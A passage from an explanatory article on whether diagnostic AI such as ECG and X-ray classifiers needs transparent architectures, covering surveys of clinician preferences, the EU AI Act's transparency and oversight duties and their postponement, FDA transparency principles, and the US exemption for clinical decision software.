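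In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), clinicians who work with ECGs were unsure whether patients would prefer explainable AI, but generally agreed that patients want accurate systems and a clinician who takes responsibility. Physicians themselves seem keener on explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of responding physicians preferred explainable AI, although the researchers did not ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

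Participants in these studies were never asked to weigh a loss of accuracy as small and specific as the BagNet's. A more useful survey would show patients the expected numbers of missed cases and false alarms for two models, along with an example explanation from each.

### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a transparent architecture.

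Most diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and describe any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. A developer could meet these duties with an opaque network if it came with good documentation and suitable tools for interpreting the results.

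These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The FDA, with the Canadian and British regulators, published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024. Its non-binding principles call on developers to tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". That wording allows models whose logic nobody can describe. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 also focuses on documentation, testing and clear labelling.

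US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, so even a transparent X-ray or ECG classifier cannot qualify. An additive model that uses patient records might qualify if it met the other conditions.
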